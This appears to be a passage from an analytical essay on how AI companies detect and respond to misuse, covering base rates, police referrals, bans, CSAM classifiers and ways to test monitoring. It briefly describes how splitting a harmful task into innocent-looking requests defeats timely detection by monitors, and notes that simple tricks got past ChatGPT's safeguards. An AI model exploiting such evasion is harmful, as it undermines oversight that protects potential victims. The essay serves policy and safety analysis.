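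Some researchers now adjust their results for the rarity of what they are trying to detect. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of software that judges unfinished AI transcripts, reports precision, the share of flags that are correct, at a base rate of 8%. At that rate, 44% of the flags from a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would be correct. If one user in a million were planning harm, about one in 111,000 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

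A single score can hide large differences in how many people a system escalates. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated test of software that looks for employees who threaten their own company, two models had the same score on a common measure that combines precision and recall, but one escalated three people and the other escalated 41.

### From a correct flag to a prevented attack

The 720 people left after review were planning violence, but an unknown share would have changed their minds or been talked out of it. The next table gives results for three possible values of that share, assuming that a ban alone stops 5% of would-be attackers, because few attackers need a chatbot, and that a referral stops half.

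| Share of the 720 who would have attacked | Would-be attackers | Stopped by bans alone | Stopped by referrals | Referrals per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 0.4 | 4 | 480 |
| 10% | 72 | 4 | 36 | 48 |
| 50% | 360 | 18 | 180 | 10 |

Referrals stop between four and 180 attacks, depending on the row, although the software and the reviewers perform identically in every row. Perfect recall would raise any of these numbers by only a ninth. In the middle row, 1,648 of the 1,720 people reported to the police (96%) would never have attacked anyone. Many governments would still accept 48 referrals for each attack stopped if most led to a short visit, but they might not if most led to weeks in custody.

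The Florida financial analyst's case shows why a referral can achieve more than a ban, since closing his ChatGPT account would not have imposed the restrictions in his probation. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), the terms forbid him to contact his former girlfriend or own a gun, and require him to wear an ankle monitor for the first two years.

At the rate of its 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would make about 800 a year, roughly half of the 1,720 in the example. That total would be consistent with 400 real planners or with only four. OpenAI says that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and Rijo found that it supports this claim with links to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about the Brazilian farmer, whom the authorities released in August with an electronic bracelet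 and an order to stay away from his son. These two cases, one of them contested, provide very little evidence about the other 198 or more referrals.

### Which kinds of misuse resemble fraud

Violent plots are the hardest case, and most misuse of AI is easier to study.

| Type of misuse | How common | Who can confirm it | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and routine hacking | Common | Victims, banks, security firms | Card fraud |
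| Child sexual abuse images | Common | A trained reviewer, by looking | Baggage screening |
| Threats against a named person | Uncommon | Police and the person threatened | Referrals to Prevent |
| Mass-casualty plots | Very rare | Often nobody, if someone steps in early | Terrorism |

Scams leave victims who know they have lost money. In February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to romance scammers and others, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). But victims complain to their banks, which don't know that the scammer used a chatbot, and the AI company doesn't know about the losses. If banks and AI companies matched phone numbers, websites and payment details, they could measure how much a scam operation stole before and after a ban. With thousands of cases a year, they could also randomly assign different responses and compare the results, as payment companies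 do.

A reviewer can confirm a child abuse image without predicting anyone's behaviour, and American law requires companies to report such images when they find them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for the first half of 2026, about 300 times the company's recent rate of violence referrals.

Companies have published the most useful figures on detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI released a new classifier for such images in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the old classifier while finding about the same number of abusive ones. At one outside company that tried it, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags.

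OpenAI also published the classifier's weaknesses. It detected 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that other developers don't publish such figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers are better. They argue that OpenAI deserves credit for the disclosure and should now show improvement. Even good detection figures don't show how many children the reports protected, because that depends on what the police do with the reports.

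Detecting mass-casualty plots poses the same problems as detecting terrorism, so a company's reported success against scams is little reason to trust its results against attacks.

### What an AI company can see and do

Defenders of AI monitoring can point out that Jonas and Harper's argument was about indirect signs, such as purchases and phone calls. Chatbot users often state their intentions directly. The Florida man wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and according to Huxiu he also told ChatGPT that she didn't know about these threats. A search of phone records would not have revealed these statements. In the worked example, a flag makes a person about 9,000 times as likely to be a planner, compared with 99 times in the security agency's case, and only direct statements could plausibly make a flag that informative.

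The advantage shrinks when users are careful. Someone who wants help with a crime can split the task into small requests that each look innocent. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 ways of monitoring on about 6,200 transcripts, including attacks of this kind. The best monitors usually rated the harmful transcripts as more suspicious than the harmless ones. But the researchers also checked whether the first flag came between the AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the crime, and every monitor did poorly on this test when the attacks were split up. In one example, the agent sends a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 would be correct but too late to prevent the theft.

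A provider can also refuse a request immediately, which police and security agencies can't do. A refusal doesn't require anyone to decide whether the user is dangerous, and a mistaken refusal does little harm. If the software refused all 100,000 harmless users it flagged and each lost five minutes, they would lose about 350 days in total. If the police held only the 1,000 who remained after review for one day each, those people would lose 1,000 days, and some would also lose jobs or friends.

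A refusal prevents harm only if the user needed the answer. It could matter a great deal if a novice wants to make a biological weapon, but hardly at all if an attacker already has a knife. Models can also fail to refuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its model's safety performance can get worse over long conversations. Those are the conversations in which a user is most likely to be fixated on violence.

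Companies are adding responses to misuse that fall between refusing a request and banning the user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and to pause the account if this happens several times. Users who look for child abuse material will see a warning that includes where to get help, and will lose access for 24 hours. Because these measures are mild and reversible, companies can accept many false flags.

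OpenAI is also making ChatGPT give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. This avoids the base-rate problem because the company doesn't have to identify which users are dangerous. But historians and journalists also get less detail, and an attacker may find the same information elsewhere online.

### Why AI monitoring might do worse

Fiction, research and anger can look like planning. OpenAI says that its reviewers also consider a user's past behaviour, but they are still mostly reading text that the user wrote. A short story that the software wrongly flagged may mislead the reviewers too, in which case the assumption that they uphold only 1% of false flags would be far too optimistic.

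In the Florida case, detectives compared the chats with text messages the man had sent to his former girlfriend. New information like this makes an extra stage of review worthwhile, but only the police had the messages. An AI company may therefore be unable to clear many harmless people before reporting them.

Publicity about referrals may make monitoring less effective. Huxiu warns that people who fear surveillance may censor themselves, including those who need help. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that fear of forced intervention can lead patients to conceal suicidal thoughts from clinicians. If violent users react similarly, monitoring will catch a smaller share of them, and the company may mistake the drop in flags for a drop in danger.

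Bans also create the selective labels problem, because a company seldom learns what a banned user did next. The best public data concern appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) page lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and upheld 1,700 of 52,000 appeals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes, handled appeals better or banned people for different reasons.

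More than 96% of banned users didn't appeal, so the number of mistaken bans may be higher than appeals indicate. The appeals aren't specific to violence, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaches such as using Claude from an unsupported country. They also can't show how many of the correctly banned users would have harmed anyone.

### Moving to another model

Some users OpenAI and Anthropic banned came back or switched services. Others may have downloaded an open-weight model, which runs on the user's own computer. Nobody can count these users, because no provider sees what they do with the model.

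Developers can test an open model before releasing it, but they can't refuse a request or close an account afterwards. For example, OpenAI built the open models described in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* to classify content, but it also tested how safe they were as chatbots because it couldn't stop people from using them that way.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 scammers who were all doing the same amount of harm. Of these, 200 give up, 500 move to another company's chatbot and carry on as before, and 300 move to a weaker open model and defraud half as many people. The share of the harm prevented is

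share who give up + share who move to the weaker model × reduction in the harm they do

which is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 35%. The company could truthfully report 1,000 bans. As open models improve, the 300 would lose less by switching, and the figure would fall towards 20%.

A user's ability to switch chatbots matters much less when the company refers him to the police. If they visit a man who is planning a shooting, take away his guns or warn the intended victim, the effect doesn't depend on which chatbot he uses next. A ban without a referral can backfire, because the man keeps his plan and moves to a service that may not monitor its users. The ease of switching is therefore a reason to refer the few most serious cases to the police rather than rely on bans to prevent violence.

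Companies can reduce the problem by sharing information. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange signs of child sexual exploitation on their services. A similar exchange for scams seems practical, since companies could share payment addresses and websites. Sharing the names of people who wrote alarming things would be riskier, because one company's false flag could shut an innocent person out of every chatbot at once.

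### What companies must disclose

Cheon and colleagues examined how fully companies explain their referral rules. They drew eight criteria from American privacy law and the rules on confidential counselling, such as whether the harm is serious and whether a person reviews the case, and checked 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI against them.

No company disclosed which specific facts determine a referral or whether it tells users afterwards. Only OpenAI said that people decide whether to refer, and only OpenAI limited referrals to risks to life or physical safety. That finding depends on treating OpenAI's safety notice as overriding its broader privacy policy. The three evaluators, who co-wrote the study, had to interpret vague wording but agreed on 41 of 48 judgements. The study covers only what companies publish, so their internal rules may be more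 precise.

American law lets companies disclose conversations in an emergency but doesn't generally require it. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about unreported threats of violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). Cheon and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Lior for a narrow duty to warn, modelled on therapists' duty when a patient threatens someone. Such a duty would probably lead companies to refer more people, with weaker evidence in the added cases, because they could be sued for staying silent.

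A user who is referred wrongly or needlessly can face serious consequences. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported faces a second-degree felony charge. Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat laws assume the threat reached another person, so it is unclear whether words typed only to a chatbot qualify. They recommend separate controls on using the conversation to punish the user.

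Privacy advocates have reasons to distrust safety arguments. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* accepts that safety and privacy sometimes conflict but notes that governments and companies have used child safety as a "cudgel to weaken privacy protections". That history is a good reason to ask for proof that monitoring works before expanding it, and to make any tests of it as unintrusive as possible.

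The EU's Digital Services Act requires regular reports on content moderation, but the totals can mislead. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings to users as suspensions, so a reader who takes the suspension figure literally would overestimate how many people lost access. OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or error rates.

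### Five ways to test the monitoring

Companies could find out much more than they now publish. Each test answers a different question, and some intrude much more than others.

| Test | What it measures | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test accounts | Recall and speed on known scenarios | Almost none |
| Random review of unflagged accounts | Misses in real use | High, since most of the people are innocent |
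| Staggered changes of threshold | The effect of a looser or stricter rule | Moderate, since reviewers read more chats |
| Follow-up of referrals with police | Precision of referrals | Moderate, since police records about individuals move |
| Independent case review | Whether flags changed what people did | Moderate, since outsiders read private chats |

The obvious first test of a monitoring system is to plant fake accounts. Testers could write 300 realistic plots and 300 stories or research projects that only sound like plots, and enter them through accounts that look ordinary. If the company caught 270 of the plots, its recall on them would be 90%, with a margin of error of about three points. The reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are fake, and a colleague who does know must stop any referral before it reaches the police. The test's weakness is that real attackers may not write the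 way testers imagine.

Outsiders already run simpler tests. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the Center for Countering Digital Harm posed as child users and judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies harmful, and 82% when it used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. The test did not show whether OpenAI flagged the accounts, which only the company could reveal.

Reviewing random unflagged accounts can show how much common misuse the software misses, but it fails for plots, as it did for the security agency. If staff read the chats of 10,000 unflagged users, they would have about a one in 1,000 chance of finding even one of the 100 planners the software missed. But if one user in 1,000 runs scams and the software catches 90% of them, a random 100,000 unflagged accounts would include about ten scammers, enough to estimate that the software catches between 85% and 96% of all scammers.

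That would still mean examining the private conversations of almost 100,000 innocent people. The company could reduce the intrusion by hiding names, using software to summarise the chats first and sampling more heavily just below the threshold, as Stripe did with payments. It could not justify the intrusion to look for violence, because the review would find almost nothing.

A company that wants to change its threshold could introduce the change across regions or accounts in random order. It could then compare scam victims' losses between the early and late groups. This wouldn't work for attacks, because there are too few of them. If a looser rule prevented 5% of attacks, an evaluator would need about 6,100 attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could still test its new pauses for users fixated on violence by introducing them for a random half of accounts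 first. It could then see whether paused users returned to the subject less often than similar users it hadn't paused, though some paused users might have moved to other services.

Following up referrals would show how often they lead police to evidence of a threat, which is the most valuable missing number. For each case, the police could return a short form recording whether they found a weapon or signs of preparation, whether they already knew the person, and what they did. If they found signs of preparation in 40% of 200 referrals, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. An independent body could receive the forms and give the company only the totals. The police would also have to record cases where they found nothing, which they have little reason to do unless someone asks.

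Cheon and colleagues recommend telling people about a referral once any danger has passed. This would add another check, because people can't complain if they don't know a company reported them.

Independent reviewers could trace the effect of each flag, as the American privacy board did with phone records. They should choose the cases themselves at random, include some the company decided not to refer, and judge each one before learning what happened next.

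Independence matters because companies aren't always neutral. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that one of Anthropic's two known referrals concerned a user who allegedly threatened its chief executive. Anthropic may well have been right to report the user, but a company will find it hard to judge such a threat as it would one against a stranger. A review of 200 referred and 200 unreferred cases would let a few more people read conversations that company staff had already read.
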